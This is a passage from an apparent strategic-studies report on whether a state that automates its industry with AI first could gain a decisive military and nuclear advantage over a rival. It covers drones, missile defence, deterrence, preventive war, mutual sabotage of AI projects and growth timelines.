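Eight years later Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* that GDP and population are misleading measures of power because they don't subtract the resources a country needs to feed, police and protect its people. As a rough proxy for what is left, he multiplies GDP by GDP per head. On 2024 figures, the United States scores about ten times as high as China by that measure at market exchange rates, and about two and a half times as high after adjusting for price differences. Yet China makes 13 times as much steel as the United States. Automation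 would change the calculation, because robots need upkeep but no schools or pensions, so output per person would be a worse guide to how much a state could spare for war.

Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, puts more weight on how armies use their troops and weapons. An army that disperses, hides, keeps reserves in depth and coordinates its infantry, armour and artillery can survive firepower that would destroy one caught in the open. According to The Dupuy Institute's summary of his views, Biddle concedes that predictions based on this idea have also done poorly. He finds no empirical support for Lanchester's theory or for the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. After a plateau, both sides could train their AI in the same tactics and install it in every machine, which would narrow differences in skill and make numbers more important.

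Several states have lost to poorer opponents. Britain and France together had a prewar GDP about a quarter larger than that of Germany and Austria, but Germany conquered France in six weeks. China's economy was about 1.4 times the size of the Japanese empire's when Japan attacked in 1937, but it was so poor and agricultural that it collapsed. The United States failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan against opponents with a tiny fraction of its output. The last two defeats are stronger evidence against a plan to occupy the follower than against a plan to destroy its industry.

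*Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004) finds that the side with more resources won both world wars, once its enemies had failed to win quickly. In the Second World War, the Allies made at least about twice as many of nearly every type of weapon as the Axis. Harrison says British and American troops often lost when evenly matched in men and guns, and prevailed because they had more of everything. This is the most encouraging evidence for a leader relying on scale, but the winning side needed years of fighting to turn its resources into victory.

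### Drones and interceptors

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of cheap weapons used in large numbers. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024 and planned to buy some 4.5 million in 2025. A pilot steers each drone into a target by video link. The drones cost around $500 each, and many small workshops assemble them, largely from Chinese civilian parts. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in early 2025 that drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. It also estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones never reached their targets.

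Both sides had so many drones that neither army could mass its forces without being seen, and the front barely moved. Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, although its economy is more than ten times as large as Ukraine's. Western money and weapons made up much of the difference, and wealthy allies may also help a follower offset a leader's industrial advantage.

Larger attacks are more effective against a defence that can stop only a limited number of attackers at once. If a site can shoot down 80 drones in one attack, 20 out of 100 get through. Doubling the attack to 200 lets 120 through, six times as many. A leader with the larger industry can exploit this until the follower builds more interceptors.

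The price of those interceptors can decide the contest. A Patriot missile of the latest type costs about $4 million, while the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. A defender using Patriots against Shaheds could spend a hundred times as much as the attacker. Ukraine has since built interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each, less than the Shaheds they destroy, though they cannot stop ballistic missiles. If technology is frozen, the side with the price advantage at that moment keeps it.

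Production of complex weapons also grows slowly. In January 2026 the United States agreed with Lockheed Martin to raise production of the latest Patriot interceptors from about 600 to 2,000 a year over seven years. Ukraine planned to triple its drone purchases in a single year. Small drones use the same motors, batteries and cameras as civilian products, while interceptors need rocket motors and seekers that few factories make. An automated economy could build those factories faster, but it would still have to finish them before it could make many more interceptors.

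American plans to buy drones in large numbers have been modest by Ukrainian standards. Under the Replicator programme, announced in 2023, the United States promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years but, according to press reports, delivered hundreds. Under a successor programme, Drone Dominance, it plans to spend about $1 billion on some 340,000 small drones over two years. The Chinese government reportedly ordered almost a million one-way attack drones for delivery by 2026, though it has not confirmed this. China can probably expand production more easily, since its companies already make most of the world's small civilian drones.

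Most of these weapons still need a human to fly them or choose the target, so the number of trained operators limits how many can fly. Removing that limit may be expensive. At the hardware prices in Binder's estimate, enough computing to match one person costs about $9,000, or 18 times the price of a $500 drone. Cheap drones would therefore have to take instructions from a data centre over a radio link that the enemy can jam, or carry much simpler software, which may be good enough to hit a vehicle but not to hold a town.

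### Would an automated economy outproduce everyone?

Binder argues that an automated economy would need no workers in its arms factories and ever fewer soldiers, so a small country with automated industry could have more firepower than a far more populous one without it. This is persuasive when the rival has not automated. Machines that fight would remove the need for manpower that constrained both sides in the Second World War. The United States had to put 11.4 million people into uniform by 1944, and Germany came to rely on recruiting more men when its factories could not keep up.

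His claim that such an economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon goes too far. It cannot hold against a rival that has also automated and started from a larger base. It can fail even against a smaller rival, which can specialise. If the leader produces four units of arms to the follower's one and divides them equally among five kinds of weapon, it makes 0.8 units of each. The follower can outproduce it in any one kind by making only that kind.

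In both world wars, the side with less industrial output made more of some weapons. In the first, the Central Powers made 82,400 guns to the Allies' 59,900, although the Allies and their empires began the war with nearly three times the output. In the second, the Axis built as many as 6,000 ballistic missiles and the Allies built none. These leads were not enough to win either war, but a follower that wants only to survive does not have to match the leader in everything. It may need only enough mines, anti-ship missiles and drones to inflict more losses than the leader would accept.

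### Distance, bases and targets at home

A leader that has to cross an ocean must devote part of its arms output to ships and aircraft, while the defender can use trains and trucks. In late 1943, aircraft and naval equipment made up almost three-quarters of American arms production, compared with a third of Soviet production in 1944. A cargo ship travelling at 30 kilometres an hour takes two weeks to cross 10,000 kilometres and two more to return, so landing one shipload a day requires about 28 ships, plus more to allow for loading time.

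Distance most limits short-range weapons, which are the easiest to produce by the million. Small drones matter in Ukraine because the armies are only a few kilometres apart. To use them against China, the United States would have to carry them by ship or aircraft, or launch them from bases in countries such as Japan and the Philippines. Those governments might refuse, and the bases are few and within range of Chinese missiles. Even the Allies, with their huge advantage in weapons, needed British and Soviet territory from which to attack Germany. The United States would have the same problem in a war over Taiwan, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast but across the Pacific from the American mainland.

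The leader's own industry is also a target. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them close to airfields deep inside Russia and attacked bombers parked there. Factories, power stations and data centres can't move, and a state that builds ten times as many gives its enemy ten times as many places to strike, though it can also withstand losing more of them. The largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, holds roughly 4% of the computing power that the United States is expected to have at the end of 2026. Losing one such site would do little damage, but attacks on dozens of them, or on the power lines that supply them, could disable the AI that runs the factories and perhaps the army.

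History suggests that bombing alone rarely stops an industrial economy. German munitions output doubled between 1942 and 1944 under heavy Allied attack, and Harrison dates the collapse to 1945, when armies were also invading from east and west. Japan and Italy were more fragile because blockades cut off their imports of fuel and materials. An automated economy that imported its chips or magnets would have the same weakness. Modern missiles are far more accurate than the bombs of 1944, so the German example may overstate how well factories would withstand an attack today.

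### How large a margin would be overwhelming

Clausewitz thought a numerical advantage of two to one would normally ensure victory. The British and Americans built up an advantage of about three to one before they invaded France, and then needed almost another year to defeat Germany. Such ratios may be enough to win with heavy losses, but a leader that could choose not to attack would want to win with few losses.

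The fighting equations give a rough idea of how much more that might require. Suppose prepared positions make each of the defender's machines three times as effective as each of the attacker's, the rule of thumb that Biddle finds unproven. The table gives the attacker's margin in weapons at the front.

| How strength grows with numbers | Margin needed for an even fight | Margin needed to win and lose at most a quarter of the force |
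|---|---|---|
| Square law | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Linear law | 3 | 12 |
| Power of 0.7, as in the range of battles | 4.8 | 55 |

A leader that could bring only half of its weapons to the front would need twice these margins in production. If the follower also devoted twice as large a share of its output to weapons, the leader would need four times these margins in industry. Under the linear law, winning with few losses would then require an industry almost fifty times as large as the follower's.

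A ten-to-one advantage in usable weapons at the front is a reasonable working figure for an overwhelming conventional margin. It is well above the margins that won the world wars and close to what the linear law requires for a victory with few losses. No study establishes it, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as three or higher than fifty, depending on terrain, the defender's methods and the weapons of the time. The figure also assumes that the follower has no nuclear weapons. Binder's fourfold margin from a two-year head start is near the bottom of that range if every weapon reaches the front, and below it if only half do.

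## Whether superiority would permit preventive action

A tenfold advantage in usable weapons might be enough against a follower without nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both have them. To halt its rival's industrial growth, a leader has to use methods that the rival will not answer with a nuclear attack, or find a way to survive one.

### From export bans to occupation

The margins in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them, and they ignore nuclear weapons.

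| Instrument | Industrial margin needed | How scale helps | What the leader still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying chips and materials | None | It can better withstand counter-sanctions | Control of a scarce input, usually with other countries' help |
| Cyber sabotage | None | More AI workers can look for weaknesses | Access to isolated systems, and a way to tell whether the attack worked |
| Buying up supply | About 2 | It can outbid the follower | Sellers whom the follower does not control |
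| Blockade | About 3 | More ships, aircraft and drones | Nearby bases, and a follower that depends on the sea |
| Strikes on plants | 3 to 5 | More missiles than the follower has interceptors | The location of every important plant |
| Occupation | 10 or more | Millions of machines to fight and stand guard | A population that submits |

Even a small country can deny others a scarce input if it controls the supply. The Netherlands, for example, could stop sales of the most advanced lithography machines. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. A follower could lose a doubling or two as a result, but it would also have a strong reason to make the hardware itself, and denial no longer works once it does.

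Cyber sabotage can also delay a programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. A leader with more AI workers could search more systems for flaws, but the follower could use its own AI workers to find and repair those flaws.

Buying up supply is legal and can be surprisingly cheap. At $10,000 a tonne, a year's output from the world's copper mines would cost about $230 billion. But the price would rise sharply as the leader bought, and the follower could forbid its own mines from selling. Forethought asks whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital, but does not answer the question.

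A blockade would hurt China's steelmakers, who import about four-fifths of their iron ore, mostly by sea. It would hurt power stations less, because they run largely on Chinese coal. China could also stockpile ore before a crisis and melt down scrap during one. The United States is harder to blockade because it has two friendly neighbours and produces most of its own fuel.

Strikes on plants destroy capacity directly, but a fast-growing industry recovers quickly. If the follower's industry grows at rate g and the leader destroys a fraction x of it, the setback is

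ln(1/(1 − x)) / g years.

If the follower's industry grows at a rate of 0.59 a year, destroying half of it sets the follower back 14 months, and destroying nine-tenths sets it back just under four years. The leader would have to destroy about 45% of the follower's industry every year to stop it from growing. Hitting scarce plants, such as those that make chips or transformers, would do more damage per missile because the rest of the industry needs their output.

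The leader also has to know where those plants are. Satellite images show large factories and power stations but not design offices, and the follower can keep copies of its AI models anywhere. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme. A strike after the plateau would leave the follower with the AI and the designs it needed to rebuild.

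Scale would help most with occupation, which would prevent rebuilding. A common rule of thumb is that keeping order in a hostile country takes 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. For China's 1.4 billion people, that is 28 million troops, about 20 times the size of the American armed forces. Binder's model reaches 20 million robots about four years into the changeover, so an automated economy might eventually build enough machines. But they would need to be much better than today's robots to police a city, and the leader would first have to defeat a state with nuclear weapons.

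### What nuclear weapons prevent

The political scientist James Fearon argues that economic growth gives a state little military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. Before 1945, an army had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a state with nuclear missiles can destroy them even while losing the war. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

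North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Without nuclear weapons, it would need a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great power, but Fearon thinks its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He also thinks American superiority has not noticeably helped Washington make it stop developing more. He likens conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side tends to win. He likens a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is much poorer.

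In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and former White House official Nikita Lalwani made the same point. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits to what the United States can make Russia do.

Nuclear weapons do not rule out every instrument in the table. No government is likely to start a nuclear war over an export ban or a copper purchase, but nearly any nuclear state might use its weapons to stop an occupation. Blockades and strikes on plants fall in between. The follower might see either as an attack on its survival, while the leader would be fighting to keep its lead. By Fearon's logic, the follower would accept more risk than the leader. The leader might escape retaliation for one deniable attack on a chip plant, but it would be very unlikely to if it destroyed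 45% of the follower's industry every year.

To escape this limit, the leader would have to take away the follower's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Lalwani lists three ways to do so: destroying every weapon before launch, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, and shooting down the missiles in flight. Industrial scale helps most with missile defence, because factories can mass-produce interceptors.

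### Interceptors against 1,000 warheads

Suppose the follower launches 1,000 warheads, which is about what the Pentagon expects China to have by 2030. If each interceptor succeeds with probability p and the leader fires k of them at every warhead, the average number that get through is

1,000 × (1 − p)^k.

With p at 0.7, each extra round of interceptors removes 70% of the warheads that would otherwise have got through.

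| Interceptors per warhead | Interceptors fired | Warheads that get through, on average | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 90 | Nearly 100% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 8 | Over 99% |
| 6 | 6,000 | 0.7 | 52% |
| 8 | 8,000 | 0.07 | 6% |

An automated economy could plausibly build 8,000 interceptors, or ten times as many. But the calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently, and real ones share designs, software and radars. If there were a 5% chance that a common flaw made all of them miss, at least 50 warheads in an attack of 1,000 would get through on average, however many interceptors the leader built. The leader could not learn the true chance of such a flaw by testing, because nobody can rehearse an attack of that size from an enemy who is trying to deceive the defence.

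Decoys increase the number of interceptors needed. If each of 1,000 warheads travels with nine decoys that the defence cannot tell apart from it, firing six interceptors at every object takes 60,000 interceptors. In addition, most interceptors in low orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment.

The follower can also bypass the missile defence. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, small bombs smuggled in along drug-trafficking routes, and underwater drones released near ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If the follower delivered just 1% of its 1,000 warheads by such routes, ten would arrive despite a perfect missile defence.

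Missile defence becomes more useful after a first strike. If the leader had already destroyed 95% of the warheads, firing four interceptors at each of the remaining 50 would let through 0.4 warheads on average. But the surviving warheads might be concentrated on a single submarine, which Winter-Levy says can carry as many as 200. If the leader missed one submarine carrying that many and fired two interceptors at each warhead, 18 would get through.

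### Whether cheap production and mass sensing could change this

The case that deterrence could fail has become more serious because it no longer depends on an unimaginable invention. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the expense of countering nuclear forces has protected them. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 by doing most of the design and engineering, it pays to build more interceptors. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

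The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface and track missile trucks on land. Other satellites would use lasers to search the top 200 metres of the sea, and underwater drones would trail any submarine they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors would be stationed in orbit to shoot down the missiles that survived. Pimpale adds that accurate missiles with small warheads could destroy silos while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders less reluctant to strike.

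Pimpale's own cost figures support a smaller saving than tenfold. At the two American rocket companies he examines, research and development takes 28 to 48% of spending, and administration and sales take 21 to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still spend the remaining 31 to 51% on materials, components and production, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects components to become cheaper for the same reason, which would add to the saving. Robots could reduce the remaining costs, so an industrial explosion would strengthen his argument.

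Even at his price of $100,000 per interceptor, the leader has only a small cost advantage. Firing six at a $1 million missile costs $600,000. If the follower can add a convincing decoy for $50,000, the leader spends 12 times as much to stop it.

Submarines are harder to find because, as Winter-Levy explains, seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, the sea is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. An attacker must find all of them at once. The follower can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and keep its real submarines close to home, where it can sabotage the attacker's drones. Winter-Levy cites an analysis in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking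 Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits, but the United States did not attack then either.

More computing power may not help the attacker as much as it seems. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes an argument by Edward Geist of RAND that AI may improve deception more than detection and act as a "fog of war machine". Fearon adds that a disarming strike would work only if thousands of uncertain steps succeeded on the first attempt. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where every Chinese warhead was.

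*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more pessimistic, warning that autonomous weapons might destroy command centres very quickly and that the mere impression that a rival can find hidden missiles could undermine deterrence. Time may also favour a fast-growing attacker. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the first American Columbia-class submarine will take 11 years to build, from 2020 to 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. An economy that doubled every 14 months would double nine times in 11 years. But a follower can build some things much faster. China has built more than 300 missile silos since about 2020, and decoys and missile trucks take less time to build than submarines.

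Deterrence would very probably hold if technology is frozen, because the leader could only build more of today's sensors and interceptors, and no current sensor can reliably track submarines across an ocean. If research continues, the leader might find better ways to detect submarines. Its cost advantage would be largest after it had automated its industry and before the follower had, because automation would make the follower's missiles and decoys cheap too. Deterrence is therefore most at risk during this head start, when the leader is also busiest with its own changeover. Building satellites and interceptors would divert output from growth and warn the follower years in advance.

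### Why the follower might fight first

A follower that sees its rival pulling ahead has to decide what to do while it is still strong. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a rising state may promise not to abuse its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

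Suppose the follower has a 50% chance of winning a war today and almost none in five years. War would cost it the equivalent of 15% of everything in dispute, so fighting now is worth 50 − 15, or 35%, of the total. If it waits, it gets only what the leader concedes over the next five years, since after that the leader can take the rest. If those five years account for 20% of the total value, the follower does better to fight even if the leader offers it everything until then. In symbols, war is the better choice when

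p − c > s,

where p is the follower's chance of winning now, c the cost of war and s the share of the total value that falls before the balance shifts.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism lies behind several apparently different causes of war. A bargain is impossible when the shift in power is large and fast compared with what the two sides save by staying at peace. If the follower declines slowly, the leader has time to make concessions worth accepting. Binder's first doubling takes four to five years, so a race in industrial scale leaves more room for bargaining than an intelligence explosion that takes months. It also gives the follower more time to prepare for war, and the follower can use satellite pictures of new factories to estimate how long it has.

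Nuclear weapons raise c. If the follower would lose more in a war than it could possibly win, p − c is negative, and no decline in its position makes fighting worthwhile. Nuclear weapons therefore deter both the leader and the follower from starting a war, as long as both can retaliate. Sabotage could still be worthwhile because it would harm the follower far less than war. Sytsma finds that intervention works better early, which gives the follower another reason not to wait.

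The most dangerous case is a follower that expects to lose its second-strike capability. It would then have to choose between acting while its missiles still work and trusting the leader afterwards. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about a new capability, even if they are wrong. Pimpale expects such fears to lead states to build more warheads, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the superpowers took decades to develop procedures for managing nuclear risk, and that nothing equivalent exists yet for highly advanced AI.

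### Mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the temptation to sabotage as a deterrent. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. They would start with spying and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Large data centres are easy targets because they are expensive, emit a lot of heat and are difficult to put underground. If every state knows that its rivals can and would disable such a project, none should attempt one.

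Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists features of nuclear deterrence that mutual sabotage lacks. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who did it. AI progress is gradual, so a state can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Rivals may not see what goes on inside a data centre, and if they destroy one, its owner can rebuild it. The threat of sabotage may also not be credible, because the victim can threaten to retaliate. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

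*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a different objection. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage took place, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM prevents a project from succeeding instead of punishing it afterwards, so it works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. They say it also doesn't need exact red lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. Even a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They also argue that the risk of escalation comes from the race itself and would exist without their scheme.

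The reply about attribution is sound, but it does not solve the credibility problem. A saboteur who attacks openly, as the upper steps require, cannot ignore threats of retaliation the way one who expects to remain anonymous can. Rehman and colleagues' objection also still holds for a state that thinks it has a fair chance of getting through.

A plateau would change the scheme considerably. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. After a plateau, the rival would have no such process to interrupt. It would have to object to factories instead, and no single robot factory or power station is an obvious bid for domination. But factories are much easier to count than advances in software, so a treaty could limit, for example, the number of chip plants or the output of robots.

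Sabotage would also achieve less, because destroying one of several hundred factories would delay a growing industry by days, whereas destroying a huge data centre during a decisive training run might end a project. A follower would have to attack repeatedly and on a large scale, which would be hard to distinguish from war.

RAND researchers have suggested relying less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival would gain little from attacking. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In an industrial race, resilience would make an attack less tempting, but it would also take away the follower's easiest way to slow the leader. The follower might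 become more frightened unless the leader gave convincing assurances as well.

### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States once held something like this advantage. In 1945 it produced roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and about six times as much steel as the Soviet Union. It was also the only country with atomic bombs until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. It knew that the Soviet Union was a likely enemy and would eventually have its own bombs. Some people wanted to act before that happened, and Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for preventive strikes, but the United States never carried them out.

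A shortage of bombs is part of the reason. According to figures the Pentagon later declassified, the United States had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 a year later, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Few bombers could carry them, and crews needed days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

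An American attack would not have stopped the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had close to three million men under arms, many of them already in Germany and Poland. It could not reach American cities, but it could have retaliated against America's allies. A follower without nuclear weapons can therefore deter a leader if it can harm something the leader values.

Cost mattered too. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to around 1.5 million two years later, because soldiers and their families wanted the war to be over. Its factories could have equipped a much larger force, but the country used them to make consumer goods such as cars and refrigerators.

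Moral objections to preventive war were real, but their influence on policy is hard to judge. NSC 68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because a quick victory seemed doubtful. That September, the head of the Air War College lost his post after telling a reporter that he could destroy Soviet atomic sites if ordered to. The same day, President Truman said on the radio that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

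American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one eight weeks later. Despite its enormous industrial advantage, the United States did not know how far the Soviet programme had got and could not reliably locate all of its sites.

Events after 1949 help to separate these explanations. By 1953 the United States had rearmed for the Korean War and had more than 1,000 bombs. The Soviet Union had perhaps 120, few of which it could deliver to America. The United States still did not attack. A lack of weapons may explain restraint in 1946 but not in 1953, whereas the threat to Europe, the expected cost and the moral objections lasted throughout. All three favored restraint, so we cannot tell from the record which mattered most.

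Some of these restraints would be weaker for a leader with automated industry. Robots have no families to press for their return, and a government that depended less on soldiers and taxpayers could ignore public opinion more easily. A dictatorship might not share Truman's scruples. But China and the United States can each already strike the other's homeland with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do to America in 1949. One case proves little, but America's restraint counts against the idea that a state with overwhelming superiority will naturally use it to prevent a rival from arming.

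### Winning without an attack

The leader may not need to attack if the follower concludes that resistance is hopeless. Pimpale thinks a state that could disarm its rival would have enormous bargaining power even if it never used a nuclear weapon. A country that outgrew the rest of the world, as Forethought imagines, might not even need the threat of a disarming strike, because others would depend on its goods.

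Money would make concessions easier to obtain. If the leader's economy were 100 times as large as the follower's, 1% of its output would equal everything the follower produces. The leader could offer the follower's citizens several times their present income in return for a limit on weapons or a share in running the country's industry. Forethought suggests that a leader might also persuade other countries to let it take most of the resources in space by credibly promising not to infringe on their sovereignty. The commitment problem arises here too, because the promise has to hold after the leader has become too strong to punish. Handing over something valuable at the start, such as control of part of the chip supply, would make the promise more believable.

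A nuclear state can give up a great deal without being invaded, as the Soviet Union did at the end of the Cold War. Between 1989 and 1991 it let Eastern Europe go and then broke apart, even though it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Its economic weakness compared with the West was one cause, but its own nationalities and reformers played a larger part than any Western demand. North Korea, by contrast, has kept both its nuclear weapons and its government.

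A follower's rulers are most likely to concede on matters that do not threaten them, such as trade terms, technical standards, territory in space and perhaps distant allies. They are least likely to give up their own power or their deterrent, but the leader would be safe from attack only if they gave up the deterrent. If the follower kept even 100 deliverable warheads, a leader that owned nearly all of the world's industry would still have to avoid demands that the follower would rather fight than accept.

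## How many years the whole sequence would take

A leader has to build a margin over its rival before it can either attack or bargain from strength, and the rival keeps building during that time. Putting every phase on a single timeline shows what each side would have at a given date. The timeline starts on the day the leader's AI can do all human work, including physical work. That day may come years after AI can do all desk work.

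### The phases and where they overlap

The first two rows of the table come from Binder's model of the changeover, and both assume that plants run round the clock. In the slow case, the economy saves half its output and new plants take half a year to build. In the fast case, it reinvests everything beyond today's consumption and new plants start work at once.

| Phase | Slow case | Fast case | What can overlap |
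|---|---|---|---|
| Changeover, until electricity output doubles | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | Weapon design and spying |
| Fast growth, until it doubles again | 2.3 years | 1.4 years | Retooling, in the last six months |
| Retooling factories for arms | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | Fast growth |
| Producing arms | 1 year | 1 year | Growth, at a slower rate |
| Moving forces and preparing to act | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | The second half of arms production |

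If the phases run one after another, they take 8.6 years in the slow case and 5.8 in the fast one. If the military phases overlap as much as the table allows, the totals fall to 7.6 and 4.8 years.

The three military durations are rough guesses. The United States needed five and a half months to assemble its forces for the Gulf War of 1991, even though it could use Saudi ports and airfields. Retooling in half a year is optimistic, because American munitions output took about two years to climb from a tenth of its wartime peak to nine-tenths. The last phase might never end if the follower has a working nuclear deterrent.

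### Three cases for equal rivals

In the slow case, each doubling of electricity output after the first takes 2.3 years. In the fast case, the third doubling takes 1.1 years and each later one takes about a year. A third case, very fast, is the same as the fast one until output has quadrupled. After that, output doubles every eight months, which would require the better production methods that Binder thinks a robot economy would adopt.

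| Years until the leader's electricity output reaches | 2 times today's | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4.3 | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| Fast | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Very fast | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

In the slow case, a leader with a two-year head start quadruples its electricity output after 6.6 years. By then, an otherwise equal follower has been expanding for 4.6 years. The follower doubles its output in the first 4.3 years, and growth over the remaining 0.3 years multiplies that by 2^(0.3/2.3), or 1.09, which brings it to 2.19 times today's output. The leader therefore produces 4/2.19, or about 1.8, times as much electricity as the follower.

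The next table repeats this calculation for each case, assuming output grows steadily between the dates above. The last column gives the margin once both sides have finished the changeover and grow at the same rate.

| Case | Head start | Margin when the leader reaches 4 times | Margin at 8 times | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 year | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Slow | 2 years | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
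| Slow | 4 years | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Fast | 1 year | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Fast | 2 years | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Fast | 4 years | 4.0 | 6.2 | 16 |
| Very fast | 1 year | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Very fast | 2 years | 2.4 | 3.9 | 8 |
| Very fast | 4 years | 4.0 | 7.0 | 64 |

In the fast case, Binder's fourfold margin from a two-year head start appears only in the last column. There the follower completes its changeover almost seven years after the leader began, when the leader's output is 32 times today's. Copper and oil would probably run short well before that, at around ten times today's economy. The 64 in the bottom row is even less realistic, since it would need a leader 256 times its present size. The column for eightfold output is therefore the safest guide to what a leader could reach with present methods, and no margin in it exceeds 7.

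A ten-to-one margin appears in only two of the nine combinations, both with a four-year head start. The leader reaches it after about six years in the fast case, when its output is 18 times today's, and after about five in the very fast case, when its output is 13 times today's. Arming and deploying would add one or two years. In the slow case, the leader would need a 7.6-year head start to reach the same margin.

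The slow case may assume growth that is a little too slow. Binder estimates that a mature automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which would turn a two-year head start into a margin of 2.3 instead of 1.8. A country that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. Even with full reinvestment, he expects its economy to take closer to two years than one to double, so the same head start would give a margin between 2 and 2.5.

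A two-year head start by itself gives the leader surprisingly little advantage. When the follower begins, the leader has less than 1.4 times the follower's electricity in the slow case and about 1.8 times in the fast case. Its lead in metals and machinery would be larger, because those industries double within months. The leader could surprise its rival by switching those industries to arms production early, but that would use up machine tools it needs for the changeover.

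A leader that arms later also loses part of its margin. In the fast case, suppose a leader two years ahead has just quadrupled its electricity. If it stops growing for a year to put everything it can spare into weapons while the follower keeps growing, its industrial margin falls from 2.4 to 1.6. It then has to use its weapons, or threaten to use them, soon.

### A leader half the follower's size

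If the leader starts with half the follower's industry, every margin in the table halves. In the fast case with a two-year head start, the leader draws level after about three years. Its margin is 1.2 when its electricity output has quadrupled, 1.6 when that output has grown eightfold, and 2 in the end. In the slow case, the same head start leaves the leader permanently at about nine-tenths of the follower's output, even though it automated first.

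The United States would be in roughly this position, since it generates less than half as much electricity as China. If its allies contributed their industry, it would be much closer to the equal case.

### How long leads in AI have lasted

Head starts of two and four years are long compared with the gaps between AI developers today. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

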